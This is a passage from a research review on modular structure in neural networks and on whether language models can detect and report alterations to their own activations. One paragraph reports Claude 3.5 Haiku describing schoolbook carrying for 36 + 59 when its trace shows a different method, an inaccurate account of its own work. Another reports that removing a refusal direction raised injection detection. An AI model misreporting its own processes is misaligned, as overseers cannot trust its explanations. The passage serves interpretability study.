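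The researchers then added random noise to the neurons during training. Noise of a constant size left the inputs mixed. But when the noise grew with a neuron's activity, as it does in the brain, the network developed four separate channels. They derived a penalty that has much the same effect without any noise:

penalty = sum over connections of (weight² × activity² of the neuron it comes from)

A neuron with activity 3 and one outgoing weight of 2 adds 2² × 3² = 36 to the new penalty. Constant noise corresponds to ordinary weight decay, which penalizes mixed and separate channels equally. Unlike Golechha and colleagues' clusterability loss, the new penalty doesn't require assigning neurons to clusters in advance.

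The result may also help explain why dropout made Filan and colleagues' image classifiers more clustered. If a neuron has activity h and dropout turns it off with probability p, the average squared error is p × h², which grows with activity. Qian and colleagues found that dropout also produced separate channels in their network.

The number of training examples needed for separate channels to appear grew exponentially with the number of independent functions. The network has to learn from examples that an output does not depend on the other inputs, and the space of possible inputs grows exponentially with their number. The penalty is therefore least useful when data is scarce, which is when extrapolation matters most.

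### A hill made of two parabolas

Qian and colleagues next built the separate channels into the network by hand and tested whether they help with extrapolation. The target was a Gaussian function of two inputs, which looks like a round hill with its peak at zero:

f(x₁, x₂) = exp(−2(x₁² + x₂²))

This splits into one function per input. Each channel squares its own input, and later layers add the results and convert the sum s into exp(−2s).

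The researchers trained the network on points where x₁ and x₂ have the same sign and tested it on points where the signs differ. The combination (0.6, −0.5) is new, but training included x₁ = 0.6 with positive values of x₂, and x₂ = −0.5 with negative values of x₁. A network that has learned to compute x₁² and x₂² adds 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61 and outputs exp(−1.22), or about 0.30, which is correct.

The network with separate channels had almost the same error on new points as on training points, and its channels had learned parabolas. A fully connected network and a bottleneck network both did much worse on the new points than on the training points. The bottleneck network resembled the one with separate channels, except that its first hidden layer mixed the inputs. The results were similar when the researchers replaced the Gaussian with combinations of random waves.

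Separate channels did not work in two or three of 20 runs, because the network learned another solution that fits the training data equally well. In its simplest form, each channel gives a negative square for a negative input, and the later layers ignore the sign of the sum. The output is still correct when both inputs have the same sign, but for (0.6, −0.5) the sum is 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.11, and the network outputs exp(−0.22), or about 0.80, instead of 0.30.

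The test favours the modular network because its design matches the structure of the target. If the hill were stretched along a diagonal, the effect of x₁ would depend on x₂, and the two separate channels would no longer match the target. The network had also seen the full range of each input in training, so the test measures how well it handles new combinations of values rather than values outside that range. Because the researchers wired these channels by hand, it remains open whether channels that emerge in training would help as much.

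### When is success guaranteed?

Li (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, proved that under certain conditions, a network that gets all its training examples right must also get new combinations right. The network's steps must match the structure of the task, and each intermediate value must contain all the information that the next step needs, with no unnecessary distinctions. Li checked the proof by computer.

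Li's example task has three inputs, each 0 or 1, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The network first computes whether the first two inputs differ, then combines the result with the third input. Training covers every case except 100 and 110.

For 100, the first two inputs differ and the third is 0. The same is true of 010, which was in the training data and has the answer 1. If the network represents "10" and "01" by the same intermediate value, its final step receives the same input in both cases, so it must give the correct answer to 100. But if it represents them by different values, the final step has never received the value for "10" together with a third input of 0, so the training data doesn't determine its output.

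The failed runs on the Gaussian had a similar problem. Their channels matched the structure of the task but still distinguished 0.5 from −0.5, a distinction the correct solution discards.

The theorem assumes that every step receives only inputs that it also received in training, so it could apply to longer inputs if the network repeats the same step, but it doesn't cover unfamiliar values. A network that violates the conditions may still answer correctly, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Building in the right structure also requires knowing what that structure is.

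### Two networks that draw the same skull

Ordinary training may not find such structure even when it exists. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that networks trained by gradient descent tend to have *fractured entangled representations*. "Fractured" means the network has several mechanisms for something that should have only one, such as adding numbers. "Entangled" means mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other.

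Their main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a former website where people bred pictures by choosing their favourites from a set of variants. A small network drew each picture by converting the coordinates of every pixel into a colour. Users who kept choosing whatever looked interesting eventually bred a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train a network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull.

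The two pictures look identical, but the networks' neurons behave differently. Each network takes only coordinates as input, so the activity of each neuron can also be drawn as a picture. Many neurons in the evolved network show symmetrical patterns, and some correspond to features such as the eyes or mouth. The trained network's neurons show irregular patches, with no clear symmetry before the output layer. Changing a single weight in the evolved network can open the mouth or make one eye wink, whereas in the trained network such changes distort the whole picture.

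The trained network could still have the same structure in patterns spread over many neurons, as in Saha, Bergen and Khosla's experiments. To check this, Kumar and colleagues looked at combinations of neurons. They also changed the weights in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on how one divides up the activity. The trained network still looked disorganised.

They suspect that the order of learning matters, since the skull's evolutionary ancestors were symmetrical long before they resembled a face. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that models draw an analogy more easily when they learn the shared property first. But the comparison covers only a few pictures, and people had selected the evolved networks over many generations. It shows that the same output can come from very different mechanisms, but it doesn't test whether the evolved network extrapolates better, because it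 changes the network's weights rather than giving it new inputs.

The evidence from language models is weaker. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. Kumar and colleagues infer that it had separate mechanisms for adding different things, although one unreliable mechanism could make the same mistake. GPT-4 got such sums right, but Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this could mean either that the mechanisms had merged or that GPT-4 had enough separate ones.

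### Can gradient descent find better structure?

Later experiments suggest that gradient descent can do better when redundant neurons are removed. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained networks on the same kind of pictures and repeatedly removed neurons whose activity closely resembled another's in the same layer. They then changed one weight at a time and had a vision-language model judge whether the picture still showed the same object. The table gives the share of weights for which the model judged that it did.

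| Network | Skull | Butterfly | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Trained, similar neurons removed (best version) | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Trained, other pruning methods | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Scores peaked at a particular number of layers for each picture, and which connections were chosen mattered more than how many. But a weight with almost no effect also passes this test, so the score measures robustness as well as structure.

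*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a version of Picbreeder in which vision-language models choose the pictures. The resulting skull network was less fractured than the one trained by gradient descent, but its parts matched features such as the mouth less neatly than the parts of the original Picbreeder network did.

Two of the researchers who proposed the fracture hypothesis co-wrote *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026). The team added a small second network that compresses and reconstructs the main network's activity. Training penalizes the main network for reconstruction errors, which encourages regular patterns. In a butterfly network this produced more symmetrical neurons, though not with every set of initial weights.

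They also trained a small transformer on half of all division problems in arithmetic that wraps around at 97. Such networks often memorise the training problems long before they can solve the others, a delay known as *grokking*. With weight decay alone, the transformer typically took 98,000 steps to solve at least 99 percent of the unseen problems. The best version of the new penalty reduced this to 8,000.

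The effect on learning new combinations of familiar numbers is large, but better structure may not explain all of it. In one set-up, a second network with fixed random weights, which had learned nothing about regular patterns, reduced the time to 33,000 steps, compared with 13,000 for a trained one. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from compression in general. The transformer also eventually solved the problems without the penalty, so the penalty sped up generalisation but wasn't necessary for it.

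### The same sum in digits and words

If language models have fractured mechanisms, they might use different neurons for 2 + 5 and "two plus five". De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, tested this in 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights. For each format, they used attribution patching to find the 1 percent of neurons that most influenced the model's answer.

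| Format | Median accuracy | Average Jaccard overlap with the digit circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

Random sets would have an overlap of about 0.005. An overlap of 0.145 means that about a quarter of the neurons in the digit circuit are also in the English one. Han and colleagues, largely the same researchers, had reported that arithmetic in different formats relies on the same neurons, but the sharing here appears to be only partial. Some difference is unavoidable, because a model needs to read number words as well as add.

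Models with more overlap were better at arithmetic in English and Spanish words, but the trend for Italian was not statistically significant. On individual problems written in words, a model almost always failed when it hardly used its digit circuit, and was more likely to succeed, though it could still fail, when it did use it. Activation patching confirmed that the circuit's causal effect on the answer predicts success. But the model's uncertainty about its next token predicted success about as well in English and better in Spanish and Italian.

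These results fit the idea that reuse helps a model generalise, though de Varda and colleagues did not vary how much the formats share. Arithmetic may also be an unusually favourable case. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit found on one version of a task often fails on another, but found no such failure with the arithmetic variants it tested.

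Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, came closer to the transplant experiment missing from Cai and colleagues' work. In three Llama models, they found neurons that matter for arithmetic whether a problem is written in symbols, Python code or words. When a model got a calculation right in one format but wrong in another, they copied these neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 percent of the failures in addition and subtraction.

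Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share a circuit and that failures come from the state of its neurons. However, in the largest model, they copied activity only from neurons in the second half of the layers, starting around where a probe can first read the answer. The copied activity may therefore have contained the answer. If so, the experiment shows that the formats share neurons for expressing an answer, but not necessarily for calculating it. Copying activity only from layers before the answer is readable would be a stricter test.

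## Evidence from altered activations: can a model notice and name a change inside itself?

Naganna and colleagues corrected a model's arithmetic by copying activity from one run into another. Similar interventions can test what a model can report about itself. Asking a model how it works proves little, because its training data contains many descriptions of people examining their own thoughts, and it can imitate them without any access to its own processing. Researchers can check the model's answer only if they know what was happening inside it, and the surest way to know is to change something inside it themselves.

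### How concept injection works

*Concept injection* means adding a vector that stands for a concept to a model's activations and asking the model whether it notices. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used the following procedure:

1. Record the residual stream in one layer at the end of the prompt "Tell me about bread."
2. Do the same for many other words and subtract their average. The remainder is a vector for what sets "bread" apart from other words.
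3. In a new conversation, explain to the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so in some trials.
4. Multiply the vector by a chosen strength and add it to the residual stream in the same layer, at every position from just before the question to the end of the answer.
5. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.
6. Ask the same question in other trials without adding anything.

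Suppose the activations had only three numbers. If they were (4, 1, 3) for "bread" and averaged (3, 1, 1) for other words, the concept vector would be the difference, (1, 0, 2). At strength 2, the researcher would add (2, 0, 4) to the residual stream at each position.

The prompt is identical with and without the injection, so a reliable difference in the answers must come from the change inside the model. The researcher also knows the right answer, which is "no" without the injection and "yes, bread" with it. However, the vector may carry meanings besides the intended one, and nothing like an injection ever happens to a model in training, so the results may not apply to its ordinary states.

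### What counts as introspection, and how often it happens

Lindsey requires four things of a report before it counts as introspective awareness:

- *Accuracy.* The report has to be true.
- *Grounding.* It has to depend on the state it describes. A model that calls itself a transformer because its training data did so is accurate, but it would give the same answer whatever its activations were.
- *Internality.* The influence must not pass through the model's own output. A model that has just written three sentences about bread can infer from them that something is pushing it towards bread.
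- *Metacognitive representation.* The model has to register a fact about its state before it reports that fact, instead of just turning the state into words.

The last criterion is the reason for asking a yes-or-no question. A strong "bread" vector makes a model likely to say "bread", so that effect alone could produce the answer "I am thinking about bread". The vector doesn't directly make the model say "yes", so some further step has to connect the vector to that answer. Lindsey treats this as indirect evidence and acknowledges that the experiments do not identify a metacognitive representation.

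The experiments covered nine Claude models, up to Claude Opus 4.1. A trial counted as a success only if the model said it detected a thought before mentioning the concept, identified it correctly and remained coherent. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20 percent of trials. None of the nine models reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The 20 percent figure is for the best layer and injection strength found in a search, so it somewhat overstates the models' ability. But it is not an upper limit, because much more capable models have appeared since Opus 4.1 was released in 2025.

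Opus 4.1 detected injected concepts best when they were added about two-thirds of the way through the model. It usually missed weak injections, and very strong ones produced garbled text. Sometimes the concept influenced the answer even though the answer reported no injected thought. With the vector for "ocean", the model wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

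Lindsey tested two simpler explanations for the model's reports. Injections did not increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions whose normal answer is "no", which suggests that they don't just make the model say "yes" to everything. The model also still succeeded in 18 percent of 50 trials when the prompt invited it to discuss any concept if it detected nothing. This is evidence against the explanation that the model claims to detect a thought only because doing so lets it talk about the injected concept.

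In another experiment, Lindsey tested Opus 4.1 without asking it to look for injections. Lindsey forced the model to answer a question with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. If Lindsey had added the "bread" vector to the activations before the forced word, the model more often claimed that it had meant to say it, but adding the vector afterwards did not have this effect. The model therefore seems to check its earlier activations when it judges whether it meant to give an answer. The effect was strongest in a layer slightly past the middle of the model, where injections did little in the main experiment. This suggests that detecting injections and judging whether an answer was intended rely on different mechanisms.

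### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts in two of the largest open models. They scored detection and identification separately, which matters because a model could notice a change without knowing what it is. The table shows the highest rates among coherent responses at any injection layer.

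| Model | Detected an injection | Also named the concept | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the concept was. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8 percent were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models had partial access to the concept, their wrong guesses should at least be related to it, such as "flour" for "bread".

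Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. In their view, guesses are correct because the injected vector makes the model more likely to say the concept's word as it writes. Several results fit this account. When the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen still detected it about as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less often for injections in layers 50 to 90. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the answer, while correct ones took 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

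The account may be incomplete, because for injections in layers 20 to 40, stopping the injection early made no significant difference to how often Qwen mentioned the concept. The model must therefore have kept some information about the concept from the prompt. It is unclear whether the model uses this information when it reports a thought, or whether the information just makes the word more likely.

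The controls also suggest that some of Qwen's "yes" answers came from a general tendency to agree. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in *another* model as in itself. Even at one of the better settings, it claimed in 29 percent of trials to feel as though it had hands, and in 16 percent it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections into itself more often than it made either of these claims, so the tendency to agree explains only part of the raw detection rate.

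The models may also detect more than they report. Lederman and Mahowald converted activations in the middle layers into scores for words. The probability of "yes" relative to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in trials without an injection, even when the model's final answer was "no". Later layers seem to suppress the signal.

### The circuit behind a "yes"

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), including Lindsey, looked for this suppression in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They injected 500 concepts into layer 37 of 62. The model detected 39 percent of the injections and had no false positives. To study the MLP blocks, they used *transcoders*, which resemble sparse autoencoders but reproduce a block's computation rather than the activations at one point.

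They found two types of feature. *Gate features*, mostly in layers 45 to 61, push the answer towards "No" and are most active when there is no injection. *Evidence carriers*, which are most common just after the injection layer, become more active as the injection gets stronger, and they reduce the gates' activity. Some carriers respond to subjects related to the injected concept, such as geological terms when the concept is granite. Others normally respond to interjections and other sudden turns in informal text.

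As a simplified example, suppose a single gate has an activity of 10, and the model answers "No" as long as that activity stays above 5. The "bread" vector activates three carriers, which lower the gate's activity by 1, 2 and 3. This brings it down to 4, so the model answers "Yes". A vector that activates only the first two carriers would leave the gate at 7, and the model would still answer "No". Gemma has many gates and hundreds of thousands of carriers, and no small group of carriers is essential.

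Interventions support this account. When Macar and colleagues reset the 200 strongest gates to their normal activity during injections, the detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. When they copied the gates' altered activity into runs without an injection, the model reported an injection in up to 25.1 percent of trials. Removing all the evidence carriers for one of the main gates roughly doubled that gate's activity.

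Naming the concept relies largely on other parts of the model. To measure naming separately, the researchers started the model's answer with a statement that it had detected a thought, so that it only had to supply the concept. Resetting the gates lowered the success rate on this task only from 57.7 to 46.2 percent. Detection was best for injections in the middle layers, while naming improved towards the end of the model. These results are a different kind of evidence for Lederman and Mahowald's distinction.

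The circuit is also more than a single direction that makes the model say "yes". If one direction were responsible, injecting a vector along it might trigger detection, but injecting one the opposite way should not. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model usually detects and injected the difference between the two concept vectors in each direction. Both directions triggered detection in 23.3 percent of pairs.

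### Where the ability comes from

Gemma's *base model*, the version not yet trained to be an assistant, reported an injection about as often when there was none (42.3 percent of trials) as when there was one (about 40 percent). Lindsey had also found that base models did no better than chance at detecting injections. To find out when the ability appears, Macar and colleagues tested OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model whose developers publish checkpoints from each stage of training.

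After learning to predict text, OLMo went through *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate good answers, and then *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The researchers tested the official checkpoints and also ran short versions of the training themselves. A score of zero in the table means that the model reported an injection equally often with and without one.

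| Training | Reports with an injection minus reports without one (points) |
|---|---|
| Official supervised checkpoint | −11.5 |
| Official DPO checkpoint | +9.8 |
| Supervised checkpoint, then a short run of DPO | +14.4 |
| The same, with the preferences shuffled | +0.6 |
| The same, with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |
| Supervised checkpoint, then imitation of the preferred answers only | −13.5 |
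| Base model, then a short run of DPO | +8.4 |

The comparison between good and bad answers seems to matter more than the good answers themselves. The subject of the training data mattered little, since the ability appeared to some extent after DPO on any one type of data. Much of the change is the loss of false positives. This fits the circuit in Gemma, where the gates produce a default "No" and are much weaker in the base model. But the researchers did not find out why preference training creates the gates.

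The same training also teaches chat models to refuse some requests and to deny having thoughts, which hides the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction that controls refusals from Gemma's activations, detection of weaker injections rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while false positives rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. They also trained a single vector and added it in every trial. This raised detection of concepts the vector had not been trained on by about 75 percentage points, without any false positives. The detection rate without these changes therefore underestimates how much of the signal a model can use.

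### Whether something changed, and where

Transcoders only approximate the blocks they replace, and most of these experiments needed a language model to judge the answers. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They listed ten candidate tokens in the prompt and either added a concept vector at one of them or changed nothing. The model had to answer with the label of the altered position or "none", and only the first token of its answer counted. The table shows averages over six ways of labelling the positions.

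| Model | Right position, with an injection | "None", without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

Guessing a position at random would be right 10 percent of the time. The researchers used the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials, so results for typical concepts would be lower. Random vectors of the same size did not work, so the models were not just responding to the size of the change.

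Zou and colleagues then searched for the attention heads responsible by copying heads' outputs between runs with and without an injection. In each model, 32 *gate heads* in the middle layers influence whether the model answers with a position or "none", and one or two *router heads* in a later layer influence which position it names. When the gate heads' outputs came from a run with an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs came from a run with an injection at another, the models named the router heads' position in 38 to 40 percent of trials and the gate heads' position in 3 to 5 percent.

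The injection sites probably explain why this result differs from that of Macar and colleagues, who found that no single attention head mattered much. Macar and colleagues injected the signal at every position from the question to the end of the answer, so it was already where the model needed it. Zou and colleagues altered a token earlier in the prompt, and only attention heads can move information from there to the answer.

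The gate heads may be a reusable part, because the researchers selected them using digits as labels and the same heads also worked for letters and number words. But the researchers did not test what other abilities the model loses without these heads. The heads might, for instance, help with any question that has "none" as a possible answer.

### An altered state or an unusual one?

Singh and colleagues examined two kinds of experiment that seem to show introspection. In the first kind, the model's own activations determine the right answers. Ji-An and colleagues had shown Llama-3.1-8B sentences, each labeled according to where the model's activations for that sentence fell along a given direction. After seeing a number of examples, the model could predict the labels of new sentences, which Ji-An and colleagues took as evidence that it could monitor its activations.

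The text alone can be enough to predict such labels. If the chosen direction happened to track sentence length, the model would only have to learn that long sentences have label 1. Singh and colleagues trained probes on the embeddings of the words alone, and these predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. They also tested directions with no recognisable meaning, obtained by training a probe on shuffled labels. On these, the model's accuracy fell close to what it would get by always giving the more common label.

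The same problem appeared in an experiment with prompts that contradicted what a model knew, for example by stating that the capital of France is Rome. The labels measured how strongly the model's activations favoured each answer. A classifier that saw only the embeddings of "France" and "Rome" predicted these labels as well as or better than the models did. A model can therefore succeed in these experiments without privileged access.

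Concept injection avoids this problem because the text is the same in both kinds of trial. Singh and colleagues object instead that "my activations were altered" and "my state is unusual" are true in exactly the same cases in Lindsey's trials, so the answers can't show which of them the model detects. They added trials that altered only the prompt, by telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

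Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B had a substantial detection rate and few false positives on the original task, but they also reported injected thoughts when only the prompt had changed. When the researchers added a separate answer for manipulation through the text, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose the answer for altered activations, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B, the model with the circuit of gates and evidence carriers, also failed this test.

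Models may still be able to detect injections despite these results, since the answers depended on the injected vector and Singh and colleagues reproduced the effect. But the results weaken the claim that the model has a second-order representation, with a content like "something has altered my activations". A mechanism that responds to any unusual state would give the same answers without such a representation. The gates in Gemma could work this way, since they only need to add up signs that something is out of place.

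Failing the test doesn't rule out second-order representation either. Singh and colleagues note that a system could represent the content of its own states without knowing what caused them. For example, a person may correctly notice that they feel nervous but wrongly blame the coffee. Conversely, a model could pass the test by learning to recognize a typical trace that injections leave in the activations, without having any state that represents another of its states. Singh and colleagues argue that settling the question would require evidence about the model's mechanism as well as its answers.

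Zou and colleagues object to treating anomaly detection as an alternative to introspection. On their view, a report is introspective if it depends on an internal change, does not pass through the output and is not a direct translation of the change into words. The disagreement is partly about what "introspection" means. They also found that when the concept words were put into the list without an injection, the models rarely picked out those positions. So not every change to the text looks like an injection to the models, although one unexpected word in a list is a much milder change than a claim that the model is obsessed.

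### Eight models at chance

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports the least encouraging results for introspection. Ferrara altered the activations of eight open models, with 0.5 to 15 billion weights, while they worked on ordinary benchmark questions, and asked them whether their computation had changed. The alterations set activations to zero, rescaled them, added noise or replaced them with other activations. In control trials, Ferrara asked the models the same questions about themselves but did not alter their activations.

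The results use AUROC, the probability that a random altered trial scores higher than a random unaltered one, with ties counting as half. For yes-or-no answers, "yes" scores 1 and "no" scores 0. A model that always says "yes" detects every alteration, but all its comparisons are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. If a model says "yes" in 20 percent of altered trials and never in unaltered ones, the altered trial scores higher in 20 percent of comparisons and ties in the other 80 percent, so the AUROC is 0.2 + 0.8/2 = 0.6.

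In the largest experiment, with 11,216 pairs of trials from Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, the AUROC was 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. The sample is large enough to rule out any advantage over guessing of more than about 0.15 percentage points. A smaller comparison of all eight models, with 508 pairs, was also at chance overall. Some models in that comparison gave nearly the same answer every time. Qwen2.5-7B reported no change in every trial that Ferrara could score, while Mistral-7B reported a change in 94.9 percent of altered trials and 89.5 percent of the others.

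The models' activations nevertheless contained information about the alteration. A probe on the altered layer was 95.8 percent accurate in Qwen and 75.0 percent accurate in Mistral at detecting whether Ferrara had intervened. In later layers, probes made no errors on 48 test cases. Ferrara also fine-tuned a copy of Qwen on 800 examples to report one type of alteration. The fine-tuned copy answered correctly in all 100 trials with new alterations of that type and all 100 trials without one. The question and scoring method can therefore detect the ability to report an alteration when a model has it.

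Even the original Qwen, which always answered "no", reported lower average confidence in altered trials (0.62) than in the others (0.86). This confidence distinguished the two kinds of trial only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.647.

Ferrara's interventions differ from concept injection, which could explain part of the result. However, *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports a similar result for an injected state that represents pain. The state changed the model's behaviour, probes could still detect it where the model forms its answer, and the model could be trained to name it without error. Without that training, the model reported the state no more often than in matched controls, except in one comparison where the rate was 2.2 percentage points higher.

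### Which sentence did the researchers alter?

Yes-or-no questions are especially unreliable in small models. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) found that stronger injections made such models more likely to answer "yes" even to unrelated questions, such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese, but no better at detecting an injection. Asking *where* the change is avoids this problem, because "yes" isn't a possible answer.

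In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B a task of this kind. The base model read nine numbered sentences while the researchers added a vector to its activations at every token of one sentence, and it then had to give that sentence's number. Guessing would be right 11.1 percent of the time. The model was right in 89.6 percent of trials when the vector was added in layer 0, the first layer, but in only 37.7 percent when it was added in layer 6. The injections were equally strong relative to the usual size of the activations in each layer.

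They also trained a probe to find the altered sentence from the activations at the position of the answer, with the injection in layer 0:

| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.2% | – |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The probe did much better than chance even in a network with random weights. In a separate experiment with other random networks and stronger injections, a probe could still locate the altered sentence above chance after 256 further tokens, even though the prompt never mentioned the alteration. Attention spreads traces of a large change to later positions even without training, but the model has to learn how to turn those traces into an answer.

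A high score on this task is weak evidence of a general ability to inspect internal states. The injected vector was four times as long as a typical activation vector. Activations in the first layer also mostly reflect the words in the sentence, so altering them may affect later layers much as a sentence of very strange words would. Rubin and colleagues didn't compare the two, but doing so would help determine whether the model detects something it couldn't detect in the text.

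### Why some models succeed and others fail

| Study | Models | Alteration | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Concept vector from the question onwards | Is there an injected thought, and about what? | About 20% correct |
| Lederman and Mahowald | 235 and 405 billion weights | As above | As above | Up to 54% and 32% detected, up to 14% and 13% named |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | As above | As above | 39% detected; base model at chance |
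| Zou and colleagues | 4 to 12 billion weights | Concept vector at one of ten tokens | Which position, or none? | 44 to 66% correct |
| Ferrara | 0.5 to 15 billion weights | Activity removed, rescaled, replaced or made noisy | Did anything change? | Chance |
| Rubin and colleagues | OLMo 3 32B, base model | Large vector on one of nine sentences | Which sentence? | 90% correct for layer 0, 38% for layer 6 |

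Model size explains only part of the pattern. The free-form question has mostly worked in models with at least 27 billion weights, but Qwen3-4B located more than half of the injections in Zou and colleagues' task. Results for the same model can also depend on the experiment. Llama-3.1-8B did much better than chance in Zou and colleagues' study, but its AUROC in Ferrara's study was 0.48, which is about chance.

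The type of alteration is one likely reason. Zou and colleagues chose the layer, strength and concepts that gave the best results for each model, while Ferrara didn't tune the alterations to make them easy to report. Ferrara's controls suggest that the type matters even within one model. Phi-4, for example, reported a change in 58 percent of trials with a random direction and 29.5 percent with the main alteration. But a tendency to say "yes" when something disrupts the computation could also produce this difference.

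Results also depend on what the model is asked. OLMo's base model can locate an alteration, but base models fail when they have to say whether there was one. Locating an alteration only requires finding the strongest trace, while saying whether there was one also requires a threshold for how large a trace has to be. Preference training appears to supply this threshold by making "No" the default answer. Extra information in the prompt can also help. Macar and colleagues cite an experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues in which an accurate explanation of how introspection could work raised a 32-billion-weight Qwen model's detection rate from 0.3 to 39.9 percent.

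The results are compatible if an alteration usually leaves a readable trace, but training, the injection site and the prompt determine whether that trace affects the answer. Researchers could test this in Llama-3.1-8B by pairing Zou and colleagues' injections with Ferrara's question, and Ferrara's alterations with a question that asks the model to choose a position. If the question determines success, the model should succeed whenever it has to choose a position, whereas if the alteration does, it should succeed with concept vectors under either question.

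### From an inserted vector to a module

Even reliable detection of an injected vector would not show that a model can inspect a module. The vector is in the residual stream, which never contains a module's weights. Naming an injected concept is also easier than describing a function, because the vector makes the concept's name a more likely output. Activity in the neurons that perform addition need not make the word "addition" more likely.

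Ferrara's study comes closest to testing changes to individual parts of the network. Ferrara altered single attention heads and sparse-autoencoder features in three models, and the models' answers remained at chance. When Ferrara asked which layer the change was in, the models gave a number in only 88 of 1,184 trials. In 967, they said they couldn't name a layer. Researchers have had more success training models to describe their own features, but this training adds an ability instead of revealing an existing one.

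In a more direct test, researchers could alter the neurons that Han and colleagues found for either formal or social reasoning while a model reads a text that requires neither. They could then ask the model which kind of reasoning the change would affect. The model would have to answer before attempting any task, so that it couldn't infer the answer from its own mistakes. It would also have to do better than a probe trained on the prompt's embeddings.

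Success would show that the model can link a change in a part of itself to what that part does. But it could still have learned a separate label for each pattern of disturbance, much as Ferrara's fine-tuned model learned to report one type of alteration. To show that the model represents modules as things it can compare, researchers would also have to ask it how they relate, such as whether two modules take the same kind of input, and check its answers by ablation.

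## Evidence from self-explanation: can a model describe its own features and rules?

Researchers can also leave a model's activations alone, trace how the model solves a problem and compare the trace with the method it claims to have used. In 2025, a team did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, for the sum 36 + 59. The trace showed two routes running side by side:

- *Rough size.* A feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92.
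- *Last digit.* A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5.

One route estimates the sum at about 92, and the other finds that its last digit is 5. Neither gives the answer alone, but together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. When the team asked the model how it got 95, it described the method schools teach: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The trace contains no carrying step, and the team found the same two routes in the conversation where the model gave this explanation.

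The team's explanation is that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and separately learned to add using whatever method worked during training.

Claude 3.5 Haiku also reuses the last-digit feature in very different contexts. The feature is active in a table of astronomical observations, where a period of about 39 minutes that starts at minute 6 should end at minute 45. It is also active in a citation of volume 36 of a journal founded around 1960, where the model has to work out the year 1995. When the team replaced it there with the feature for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. Yet the model described a different procedure from the one it used. This is a single case, and the tracing method captures only part of the computation, so it doesn't show how common such mismatches are.

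### Teaching a model to describe its features

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, asked whether training can make such explanations accurate. They fine-tuned models on three kinds of question, with answers that came from interpretability experiments instead of human explanations:

| Question | Source of the correct answer | Example of an answer |
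|---|---|---|
| What does this feature respond to? | A public database of feature descriptions | City names |
| What happens if an activation from another prompt replaces this one? | Activation patching | The answer changes to Italy |
| What happens without this part of the prompt? | Running the model again without it | The answer changes to C |

"Self-explanation" here means that a copy of the model was fine-tuned to explain the original, which stayed fixed.

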